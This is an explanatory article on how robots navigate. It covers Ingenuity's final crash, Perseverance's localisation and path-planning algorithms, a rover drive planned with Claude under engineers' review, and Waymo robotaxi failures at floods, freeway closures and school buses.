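Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with Perseverance, also navigated by tracking features on the ground, but with a single downward-facing camera. One camera can measure how fast features move across the picture, but not how far away they are. The software therefore calculated speed by multiplying this angular rate by the helicopter's height, assuming the ground was flat. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* says that losing a single image on an early flight made the helicopter tilt back and forth by more than 20 degrees. It still landed within 5 metres of its target.

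JPL designed the system for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground. Ingenuity flew 72 times and gradually reached very different terrain. On its 70th flight, in December 2023, it crossed the widest stretch of sandy, nearly featureless ground it had flown over, according to NASA.

The last flight, on 18 January 2024, was meant to be a short vertical hop. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds after takeoff. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), navigation errors led to a high sideways speed at touchdown. The helicopter probably hit the slope of a sand ripple hard, then pitched and rolled so quickly that the load on the spinning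 blades exceeded their design limits. All four blades snapped about a third of the way from the tip.

The investigators had flight data and later photographs but no direct record of the landing, and they called this the most likely of several possible explanations. SpaceNews reported that Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first chief pilot, said steep local slopes may also have contributed. The ripples were neither flat nor rich in features, so they violated both of the method's assumptions.

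Without its camera, a helicopter has to estimate its speed from inertial sensors, which quickly drift. If the software's estimate of its tilt is wrong by one degree, the software counts a small part of Martian gravity as sideways acceleration, which adds up to a speed error of nearly 0.8 metres per second over 12 seconds. The one-degree error is only an illustration, and the actual tilt error may have been different.

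Ten months later, Perseverance's visual odometry failed 34 times on similarly bland ground, the 75-metre stretch near the crater rim, accounting for 42 per cent of all its failures on the mission. On two of its three drives there, the rover simply stopped, whereas a helicopter that loses track of the ground in mid-air still has to land. For the third drive, engineers switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They considered this safe because the ground was firm and the rover is designed to be able to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress.

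### Matching a panorama to orbital images

Visual odometry reduces the error of dead reckoning, but its own small errors still add up. Perseverance's software therefore assumes that its position uncertainty grows by 5 per cent of the distance driven, or by 50 per cent wherever visual odometry fails. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-sol drive of 655.8 metres that ended with an uncertainty of 32.92 metres. The software widens every keepout zone by the current uncertainty, which can close off a passable gap. On one drive, the uncertainty reached about 27 metres, and the rover covered only 14 metres that sol before it ran out of permitted routes.

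To remove this uncertainty, the rover must be located on a map made from orbit. Specialists on Earth used to do this by hand after each drive, and a round of communication could take a day or more. Since February 2026 the rover has been able to do it alone. It takes five overlapping pairs of stereo images that cover the full circle around it, and software uses the measured distances to turn them into a view from above. The software then slides this view across the orbital map, typically within 30 metres of the estimated position, to find the best fit.

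The two pictures come from different cameras and often show different light, so comparing their raw brightness would be unreliable. For each pixel, the software records which of the eight neighbouring pixels are brighter, a pattern that stays the same if one picture is brighter overall or has more contrast. It counts how many of these comparisons differ between the two pictures, and also compares ground heights. The rover gets its heading from the Sun's position, so only its east–west and north–south coordinates are unknown.

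JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 25 centimetres and a processing time of about two minutes. The 25-centimetre figure is the width of one pixel in the orbital images and was the most common error in tests. Across 264 panoramas from earlier in the mission, Verma and colleagues found an accuracy of 36 centimetres, with 99 per cent of results within 93 centimetres. They measured these errors against positions found by human specialists, which are expected to be accurate only to about 50 centimetres. The tests therefore show that the software's positions are close to the specialists' positions, but cannot show whether they are more accurate. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Localization of the Perseverance Rover via Orbiter-UAV-Rover Collaborative Matching*, report a similar average of 0.4 metres for a method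 that also uses images from the air.

In its first operational use, on 2 February 2026, the software shifted the rover's estimated position by 1.27 metres after a 159-metre drive and reduced the uncertainty from 8.4 metres to 1.5 metres (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*). The actual error was much smaller than the 8.4 metres the rover had been allowing for. Planning for such a large error protects the rover, but it also blocks safe routes.

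### Maps on roads and lidar in tunnels

Many robotaxis use a similar method, matching their lidar and camera readings to a detailed map that a survey car recorded earlier. GPS alone isn't accurate enough, because it can be several metres out, especially between tall buildings, and a traffic lane is only about 3.5 metres wide. Between matches, the cars estimate their movement from wheel rotations and inertial sensors.

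The Martian landscape hardly changes between the orbital survey and the rover's arrival, but roads change often. Suppose a self-driving car's map shows a concrete barrier 2 metres to the left of the lane's centre, and a work crew moves it half a metre towards the lane. A car in the centre now measures 1.5 metres to the barrier. If its software relies on the barrier, it will calculate that the car is half a metre too far left and steer right. In a city street, the software could also check the car's position against buildings, kerbs and lamp posts and reject the barrier as a mismatch, but on a bare stretch of freeway the barrier may be the best landmark available.

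Tunnels cause a different problem for robots that estimate their motion by aligning successive lidar scans. If a robot moves by a vector t, its distance to a flat surface changes by n · t, where n is the direction at right angles to the surface. In a straight tunnel with smooth walls, n is at right angles to the tunnel's length for every surface in view, so driving forward changes none of these distances. The scans fix the robot's sideways and vertical position very well, but they look the same whether it has driven 10 metres forward or none, even if they contain thousands of points.

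This failure is easy to miss, because two such scans align almost perfectly if the software treats the robot as stationary. Visual odometry's failure on sand is easier to detect, because the software can count the features it finds. To detect the problem in a tunnel, software can add up the matrices n · nᵀ for all the points and calculate the eigenvalues of the sum, which measure how firmly the scan constrains the robot's position in each direction. An eigenvalue close to zero marks a direction in which the scan cannot reliably measure the robot's motion. The software can then take the motion in that direction from the wheels, cameras or inertial sensors, as teams did in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. However, wheels slip in mud, and cameras need light and clear air. A robot whose position estimate is off by 20 metres along the tunnel will report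 a survivor 20 metres from where rescuers need to dig.

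## How Perseverance plans a path over unmapped ground

A rover that knows exactly where it is can still drive over something that damages it. NASA's Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012, has software called AutoNav that can steer around obstacles without waiting for instructions from Earth. Early in the mission, small pointed rocks began to punch holes in the rover's wheels, and a member of the rover team told NASA that "our AutoNav didn't avoid those." The software was working correctly, but it scored the ground by features such as steps and roughness, which a small rock barely affects even when it is sharp enough to pierce a thin metal wheel.

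The damage was one of several reasons why Curiosity had driven only 1.1 kilometres with AutoNav by April 2022, almost ten years after landing. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign*, also mention the mission's priorities for taking samples. Another reason was that Curiosity is slow when it drives itself. According to McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, it covers about 103 metres an hour when driving to a point chosen on Earth, 15.7 with obstacle avoidance switched on, and 11.3 with visual odometry as well.

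A planner protects a rover only against hazards included in its model of the terrain. Curiosity's human drivers could look for sharp rocks in the pictures, but the software had no measure of sharpness, so a longer search or a faster computer would not have helped it avoid them. Perseverance has a similar limitation with sand, because its software works with the shape of the ground and a sand trap can be flat. People on Earth therefore mark suspected sand as keepout zones before a drive, along with anything else the rover should not run over, such as the sample tubes it has left on the ground.

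### Why the older planner ran out of routes

Curiosity's planner, like the one on Spirit and Opportunity, treated the rover as a disc wide enough to contain it whichever way it faced. The software could then ignore the rover's heading, which kept the calculation simple enough for the earlier rovers' slow processors. But Curiosity is roughly 3 metres long and 2.7 metres wide, so the disc had to be at least 4 metres across, and the planner would reject a 3.5-metre gap that the rover could drive straight through. It would also reject any path that passed a rock between the wheels, even if the rock was far too low to touch the belly.

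That caused few problems where rocks were sparse. Curiosity has mostly driven where rocks cover 7 per cent of the ground or less. McHenry and colleagues found that the disc caused problems above that level. At 15 per cent rock cover, the chance of finding a 100-metre path was close to zero. Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018) that Jezero Crater, where NASA wanted to send Perseverance, had areas with 15 to 20 per cent rock cover. In those areas, the old planner would have kept the rover safe but mostly unable to drive.

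### How ENav picks a path

For Perseverance, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote a new planner called Enhanced Navigation, or ENav. It works in short cycles, each typically ending with a move of about one metre. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure.

1. **Map the heights.** The software turns stereo images into a grid of ground heights around the rover.
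2. **Lay out candidate paths.** It considers a tree of possible moves, in which each move branches into several others. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026), reporting on a paper by JPL's Masahiro Ono and his colleagues, puts the number of paths at about 1,700, typically within 6 metres of the rover.
3. **Rank them cheaply.** For every path, the software estimates how long the rover would need to reach its goal, adds a penalty for rough ground, and sorts the list.
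4. **Check the leaders thoroughly.** Starting at the top of the list, it tests whether the rover's body and suspension would be safe at closely spaced points along the path.
5. **Drive the best path that passed.** The rover makes the first move and the cycle starts again.

The quantity that a perfect planner would minimise is

C(path) = α · C(goal) + β · Σ C(collision)

where C(goal) is the time estimate with its roughness penalty, the sum adds up the risk of collision at each point along the path, and α and β set how much each part counts. Calculating the first term is quick, but the second takes most of the computing time. If a full check took a tenth of a second, checking all 1,700 paths would take nearly three minutes, and checking only the top twenty would take two seconds. ENav therefore gives up on finding the best path of all. It stops once it has made a set number of checks and at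 least one path has passed.

Suppose the set number is twenty. If only the third and eleventh of the first twenty paths pass, the software picks the better of the two and doesn't check the twenty-first, which might have been better. If none of the first twenty passes, it continues down the list. In the worst case, the only safe path is the last one, and the rover stands still while the software checks all the others.

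Such delays are common on difficult ground. In simulations by Daftry and colleagues, ENav took too long in 5.3 per cent of its planning cycles on easy terrain and 20 per cent on complex terrain. It succeeded in all the easy trials but only 69.9 per cent of the complex ones. Early in the mission, the rover's drivers often planned the difficult part of a route by hand and let ENav take over where the ground became easier.

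Daftry and colleagues tried to shorten the search by training a neural network to predict from a height map where the safety check would fail, then using its predictions to sort the list. They tested this in simulation, not on Mars. On terrain data from Mars, it cut the number of checks about tenfold, even though the network had been trained only on artificial terrain. The success rate improved less, from 69.9 to 72.5 per cent on complex ground with the standard settings. The design is attractive because the network cannot approve a path. The rover would still drive only where the conventional check had passed, so a bad prediction would waste computing time but could not by itself send the rover into a rock.

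Perseverance also saves time by planning while its wheels turn. The main computer chooses the next move while a second computer processes the latest images. The main computer plans from a map whose newest images date from the start of the previous move, and from a prediction of where the current move will end. Slip can make that prediction wrong, so the software tests the chosen move again just before the rover carries it out, using the latest estimate of the rover's position. McHenry and colleagues calculated that the rover would drive less than half as fast without this overlap.

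### How ACE tests a path

The thorough check in step 4 is called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). Perseverance has three wheels on each side, mounted on pivoting arms that let each wheel climb over rocks independently. Working out exactly how all six would settle on uneven ground takes many rounds of calculation, which is too slow for the rover's processor when it has hundreds of paths to test. Otsu and colleagues replaced the exact answer with a range that is sure to contain it.

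For each point on a path, the software draws a box around each wheel, large enough to cover every spot where that wheel might touch the ground. It finds the highest and lowest ground in each box and uses these heights to calculate the extreme angles of the suspension. Each side has three wheels, and each wheel can be at its highest or lowest, which gives eight combinations. The software can ignore heights in between because, within the suspension's limits, raising a wheel always moves the arms in the same direction, so the extreme angles occur at the extreme heights.

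The sideways tilt shows how this works. If the two sides of a simplified rover are a distance w apart and their wheels stand at heights h(L) and h(R), then

tilt = arcsin((h(R) − h(L)) / w)

Suppose w is 2.4 metres. The ground in the left boxes lies between 0 and 10 centimetres, and a rock in the right boxes widens the range there to between 0 and 30. The difference in height can then be anything from −10 to +30 centimetres, and the tilt anything from 2.4 degrees one way to 7.2 degrees the other. ACE uses the larger figure. It calculates ranges for the suspension angles and the clearance under the belly in the same way, and rejects the position if the worst value breaks a limit. It also rejects positions where a wheel could drop too far.

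Any path that passes in the worst case will also pass in practice, provided that the true wheel heights lie within their ranges. But ACE can also reject a path on which the rover would have had enough clearance. Suppose a rover's belly hangs 60 centimetres above level ground and a 35-centimetre rock lies between the wheels. If the wheels stay on level ground, the clearance is 25 centimetres. But if every wheel box contains a hollow 20 centimetres deep, ACE has to allow for every wheel dropping into one, which would leave only 5 centimetres. If the minimum allowed clearance is 15 centimetres, ACE rejects the path, even if the wheels would have missed every hollow.

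In a simulated drive by Otsu and colleagues, the upper limit for the rover's forward tilt reached about 10 degrees when the true tilt was around 1 degree, because a large rock lay in a wheel box but the wheel never climbed it. Some of the ranges are also wider than the suspension physically allows, because ACE saves time by using a method that may combine a suspension angle that requires the rear wheel to be high with another that requires the same wheel to be low.

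These errors are acceptable because they only lead ACE to reject safe paths, not to accept unsafe ones. Rejecting a safe path means a detour or, at worst, the loss of a day's driving, whereas accepting an unsafe one could end the mission. ACE is still much less restrictive than the disc because it lets the rover straddle rocks and its ranges shrink as the ground gets flatter. On a perfectly level surface, they give the exact answer.

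The bounds that Otsu and colleagues describe as guaranteed depend on the accuracy of the height map. They drove a test rover called Athena for about 130 metres over sand and bedrock, and all the measured values stayed within the bounds in 98.74 per cent of the samples. Errors in the stereo measurements caused the exceptions, the worst of which were 3.2 degrees of forward tilt and 1.2 centimetres of clearance. When the software widened each range of ground heights by 1.5 centimetres at both ends, the exceptions disappeared. This supports the explanation, but because the result comes from the same drives, it does not prove that 1.5 centimetres is enough everywhere. The measured suspension angles still strayed outside the bounds occasionally in a longer campaign, which tested a rover closer to Perseverance's design for 42 days on ground with up to 15 per cent rock cover.

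The limits in ACE also do not cover everything that can damage a rover. ACE checks clearance, tilt, suspension angles and wheel drop, so it treats a pointed rock and a round one of the same height alike. ENav's penalty for roughness may steer the rover towards smoother ground, but it does not rule out rough ground. Perseverance's redesigned wheels probably protect it better than the software does against the kind of rocks that damaged Curiosity.

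### Putting a limit on the probability of failure

A worst-case check treats a one-in-a-million wheel drop the same as a likely one. Otsu and colleagues suggest that a probabilistic version of ACE, which Ghosh and others published in 2019, could reduce false alarms. In the example with the hollows, such a planner could accept the path if the wheels were very unlikely to drop into all of them at once.

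Planners of this kind often use a chance constraint, a rule that caps the probability of failure over a whole route:

P(failure anywhere on the route) ≤ Δ

The difficulty is that the software usually estimates risk one segment at a time. The union bound connects the two. If Fᵢ stands for a failure on segment i, then

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

For a route of 50 segments with a 0.1 per cent risk on each, the total risk is at most 50 × 0.1 = 5 per cent. If the segments fail independently, the exact figure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 per cent. If they all fail together, for instance because the whole route crosses the same kind of sand, the risk is 0.1 per cent. The union bound holds in either case, so the planner doesn't need information about how the risks are related, which isn't available on Mars.

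A cap on a route's total risk also lets the planner accept more risk where it is most useful. Under a 5 per cent cap, a 50-segment route can include a narrow gap with a 2 per cent risk if each of the other 49 segments stays at 0.05 per cent, for a total of 4.45 per cent. A flat limit of 0.1 per cent per segment would rule out the gap, however safe the rest of the route was.

How strict the cap should be depends on what counts as failure. A 5 per cent chance that the rover will stop early and wait for instructions is tolerable, but a 5 per cent chance of losing it is not. Even small risks of loss add up over many drives. If every drive carried an independent 0.1 per cent risk of losing the rover, the chance of losing it within 500 drives would be 39 per cent. By the union bound, limiting the risk to one in 50,000 per drive would keep the total to no more than 1 per cent.

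No one could verify a figure like that from one rover's driving. The probabilities would have to come from a model of the terrain, and such models can be badly wrong, as the team found on the loose slope below the crater rim. This is a good reason to keep worst-case limits on anything that could end the mission, and to use probabilities for delays and detours. Worst-case limits also rest on assumptions, but engineers can test an assumption such as "the height error is below 1.5 centimetres" far more easily than a risk of one in 50,000.

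### How far Perseverance has driven itself

The figure of 42.3 kilometres for Perseverance's driving up to 11 December 2025 is the commanded distance. The rover probably drove slightly less, and IFLScience's *Perseverance Has Completed a Marathon on Mars* gives 39.96 kilometres for the same date. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* reports that the rover passed Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world on 11 October 2026, having driven 45.22 kilometres.

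Maimone and colleagues report that Perseverance drove 31.9 of the 42.3 kilometres, or 75.3 per cent, in the mode that lets it steer around obstacles. For another 23.4 per cent, it followed the path from Earth without acting on what its cameras detected. They also make the usual claim that over 90 per cent of the driving was autonomous, but that figure probably includes stretches where the software assessed the ground but did not choose the path. This would fit the wording of Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), who write in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that the rover used AutoNav "to evaluate" 88 per cent of its first 17.7 kilometres. Even the lower figure of 75.3 per cent is far above Curiosity's, which is about 6 per cent.

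The clearest demonstration of ENav came in the summer of 2023 at Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field that would have taken a detour of several weeks to avoid. JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023) reports that the planned route was 520 metres in a straight line, including two stops at boulders of interest to scientists. Perseverance drove 759 metres, 46 per cent more, largely because it had to get around rocks too small to appear in orbital images. The crossing took six sols (Martian days) of autonomous driving, not counting sols set aside for science. Tyler Del Sesto, who worked on AutoNav for seven years, estimated that Curiosity would have needed about 12 more sols. He was in a good position to judge, but he was assessing his own team's work, and nobody has driven Curiosity through the same field.

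On easier ground, the rover has covered long distances without any human review. In spring 2022, on its way to an ancient river delta, Perseverance drove 5,063 metres in 31 sols, more than in the previous 13 months, and its software planned 94.8 per cent of the driving. It covered one stretch of 699.9 metres over three sols without anyone on Earth adjusting the path. Its longest drive in a single sol was on 19 June 2025. The rover covered 411.7 metres, 403 of them in the obstacle-avoiding mode, in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). Before Perseverance, the record was Opportunity's 219 metres, set in 2005.

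Planners made the journey to the delta easier before it began. They rejected a shorter route through a field of sand ripples because they expected more faults there. Instead, they sent the rover around the north side, where most of the dangers were rocks, which ENav can detect. They also cut back the science work to leave more time for driving. The record therefore shows how well the software performs on routes that people chose with its weaknesses in mind, and does not justify expecting the same performance on a route picked at random.

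### The two drives planned with Claude

People chose Perseverance's general route until December 2025, when JPL tried giving part of the job to a generative AI model. Rover drivers normally study the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. These are fixed locations the rover drives to before taking up its next instructions. For the drives of 8 and 10 December, Anthropic's model Claude, running on Earth, proposed the waypoints.

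According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the AI model used high-resolution orbital images and slope data from elevation models. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables (values the rover would report during the drive) before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

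Anthropic's own account, *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, contains more detail but comes from the company that sells the model. Anthropic says JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude then built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers reviewed the result and made what Anthropic calls minor changes. In the one example it describes, pictures taken from the ground showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

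The two accounts differ on what information Claude had. JPL says it used the same imagery and data as human planners, whereas Anthropic says it had not seen the ground-level images. If Anthropic is right, Claude had less information than a human driver, which may explain the correction. JPL also says the route was created without input from human route planners, but if drivers later changed it, that can only be true of the first draft.

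Between the waypoints, Perseverance still chose its own path. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover's height map and the alternative paths its software was considering. If Claude had put a waypoint behind a boulder, ENav would probably have found a way around the boulder or stopped. Sand is more worrying, and the one correction that Anthropic describes concerned it. ENav does not detect sand, and the rover's slip limits take effect only after the wheels have begun to lose their grip.

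The simulation could not fully make up for this either. JPL says it was meant to ensure that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, and Anthropic says it also predicted hazards along the route. But a simulation includes only the terrain that engineers put into it. If the orbital images do not show a patch of loose sand, the virtual rover will drive across it without trouble. People had to look at pictures taken from the ground to get a better view of the ripples.

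Two successful drives provide very little evidence about how often such plans would fail. A method that fails with probability p will succeed twice in a row with probability (1 − p)². Even at a failure rate of 77 per cent, that would happen about one time in twenty, so by the usual 95 per cent standard the two drives rule out only failure rates above roughly 78 per cent. To show a rate below 1 per cent, JPL would need about 300 drives without a failure. Nobody expects the true rate to be near 78 per cent, but that confidence comes from the engineers' review and the rover's own safeguards rather than from the two drives.

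Because of the review, it is also impossible to know how Claude's route would have turned out without the changes. The drives tested the model, the engineers, the simulation and ENav together, and the combination worked. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the method to halve route-planning time, but JPL's announcement does not include that estimate. JPL could learn more, at no risk to the rover, by having the model plan routes for several hundred past drives and comparing them with the ground that Perseverance later photographed up close. The most useful result would be the number of sand hazards the model missed, because ENav would not catch those.

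## How robotaxis choose between hazards: flooded lanes, closed freeways and school buses

Unlike Perseverance, a robotaxi often can't stand still when none of its candidate paths is safe, so its software has to weigh hazards against one another. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly made the wrong choice at flooded roads, freeway roadworks and stopped school buses.

### Scoring manoeuvres by expected cost

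Driving software typically chooses a manoeuvre in four steps.

1. **Predict.** For each road user nearby, the software calculates several possible paths over the next few seconds and gives each a probability. A cyclist approaching a parked van might have a 70 per cent chance of swinging out around it and a 30 per cent chance of braking.
2. **Propose.** It generates candidate manoeuvres, such as keeping to the lane, slowing down, changing lanes or stopping.
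3. **Score.** It gives each manoeuvre a cost that covers possible collisions, broken traffic rules, hard braking and delay.
4. **Pick.** The car begins the manoeuvre with the lowest cost, and the cycle starts again with new sensor readings.

Since the software can't be sure what will happen, it weights each cost by its probability:

expected cost of m = Σ P(s) · C(m, s)

Here m is a manoeuvre, s is a possible situation, P(s) is its probability, and C(m, s) is the penalty for that manoeuvre in that situation. In many systems a neural network learns part of the scoring from recorded driving, so there may be no complete list of penalties for an engineer to read. Waymo's recall filings describe its software's priorities without figures, and all the penalties and probabilities in the examples below are invented.

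Suppose a car comes to a stretch of water across the road. Stopping means a loss of 3, for the delay and the small risk of a collision from behind. Driving on means no loss if the water is shallow, but a loss of 100 if it is impassable. If the chance of impassable water is 20 per cent, driving on has an expected loss of 20, so the car should stop. At 2 per cent the expected loss is 2, so it should drive on. The two options are equal at 3 per cent, which is the loss from stopping divided by the loss from driving into impassable water. If the true chance is 20 per cent but the software calculates 2 per cent, the car drives on, with an expected loss of 20, to avoid a loss of 3.

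Setting the wrong loss can do the same damage as estimating the wrong probability. If engineers had set the loss at 10 instead of 100, the car would avoid the water only when the estimated probability was above 30 per cent, so it would drive in even with a correct estimate of 20. An onlooker could not tell the two errors apart, because in both cases the car detects the water and enters it. Fixing the probability estimate requires better perception, while fixing the loss requires changing the car's priorities.

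The penalty for stopping also varies from place to place. In a live freeway lane it might be 30, so the car should keep going unless the chance of serious trouble ahead is above 30 per cent. This threshold is reasonable when the estimate of that chance is good, but software that underestimates a hazard is more likely to drive into it on a freeway than where the penalty for stopping is lower.

The car could also slow down for a better look. Suppose slowing down carries a penalty of 1 and reveals impassable water in time in nine cases out of ten, after which the car stops, at a further penalty of 3. If the chance of impassable water is 10 per cent, slowing down has a total expected penalty of about 2.3, compared with 3 for stopping at once and 10 for driving on. But this only works if the car stops when it finds that the water is impassable.

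### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, detected water that might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept the car into a creek, as Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported.

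Manufacturers write these recall reports themselves, and Waymo left the space for the cause blank in this one. According to the report, the car had detected the water, so the software either underestimated the probability that the water was impassable or gave too little weight to the consequences. Some uncertainty was unavoidable because cameras and lidar mostly register the surface of muddy water, not its depth, but with the car's safety at stake, that uncertainty was a reason to stop.

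Waymo first tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, a stopgap that did not change how the cars respond to water. It made these changes for all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the accident. Such restrictions can take effect within hours because nobody has to write and test new driving software, but they only work if Waymo can predict where a flood will be.

A month later, on 20 May, more than two inches (5 centimetres) of rain fell in Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an unoccupied Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo told AJC (2026), an Atlanta newspaper, that the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued any flash-flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one of the inputs it monitored. The company did not answer the paper's question about how a car would respond to a flood with a different cause, such as a burst water main. A weather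 forecast would not help in that case, so the car would have to make the right choice by itself.

According to AJC, Waymo said only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston during the storms, and San Antonio had been without service since late April.

In its May filing, Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy. NHTSA marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report describing one. It is unclear whether Waymo filed it. No final remedy is publicly known, and at the end of November Rivers was still citing the flood recall as an example of Waymo restricting its cars while it looked for a fix.

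### Roadworks on the freeway

Waymo changed its driving software after a series of incidents at freeway roadworks, but the incidents resumed within months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring events and the June repair. The later entries draw on SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* and Rivers.

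| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | All driverless cars receive new software; freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 30 July | Waymo announces the return of its freeway service, starting in Phoenix |
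| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, California |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
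| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise the signs. A better way of ranking hazards would not have helped, because the cars did not include the closure among the hazards they compared. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had operational measures in place to improve the cars' awareness of closures. Such measures are sensible for planned roadworks, which a company can learn about in advance.

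Waymo's account of the Bay Area events is less definite. Waymo says the software gave the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so the filing does not show how many of the seven cars made each error. The two errors can also combine. Freeway cones stand far enough apart for a car to fit between them, and a map of obstacles would show the lane beyond as empty space. If a truck in the open lane brakes sharply, the software may give that empty lane the best score unless it heavily penalises entering a closed lane. Workers there may be out of the sensors' view.

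Passengers had no way to correct the error. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In June, Waymo said it had "identified an area of improvement" and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

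The June software addressed both possible causes. Waymo reported that it improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them a more appropriate priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The company also gave its remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered a zone. Eleven incidents in closed lanes still occurred between 1 October and 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless car permits, noted that the incidents it cited in November came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions.

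In the police incident on 6 November, officers were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic while crews clear debris or a crash further on. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo car tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

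A traffic break has no cones or signs, and the road ahead is clear, so nothing would stop a planner that relies on physical obstacles from overtaking. The June repair may not have covered this case. Waymo said the software improved a car's response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on an ordinary stretch of freeway. The footage can't show whether the software failed to recognise the police manoeuvre or recognised it but gave it too little priority.

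The California ban covers driverless service and testing on the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo then stopped freeway service in all five areas where it had offered it. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. According to Rivers, it had still not found a remedy for the closed-lane problem by 30 November.

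Waymo replied that the November encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents." That may be true as a share of all its trips. The company provides more than half a million trips a week, or nearly three million in the 40 days of the eleven incidents. If one trip in ten used a freeway, which is only a guess, there was about one incident for every 26,000 freeway trips. But most of those trips never came near a closed lane. Judging how well the cars handle closures requires the number of closures they encountered, which Waymo has not made public. The company's overall crash record, which it says is far better than that of human drivers, doesn't measure this either, because driving through a work zone without hitting anyone does not count as a crash.

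On the day it filed the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed a second one over intersections where police direct traffic. It had finished updating its cars almost two weeks earlier, on 6 November. The Straits Times reported that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. This suggests that the software stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of view. Uber's software had a comparable weakness in Tempe, where it discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed its classification of her.

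### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side, and drivers generally have to wait until the bus retracts the sign. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing for buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a detailed explanation that has little to do with sensors.

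Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up certain priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. That feature caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and it prioritized moving out of the way over staying put.

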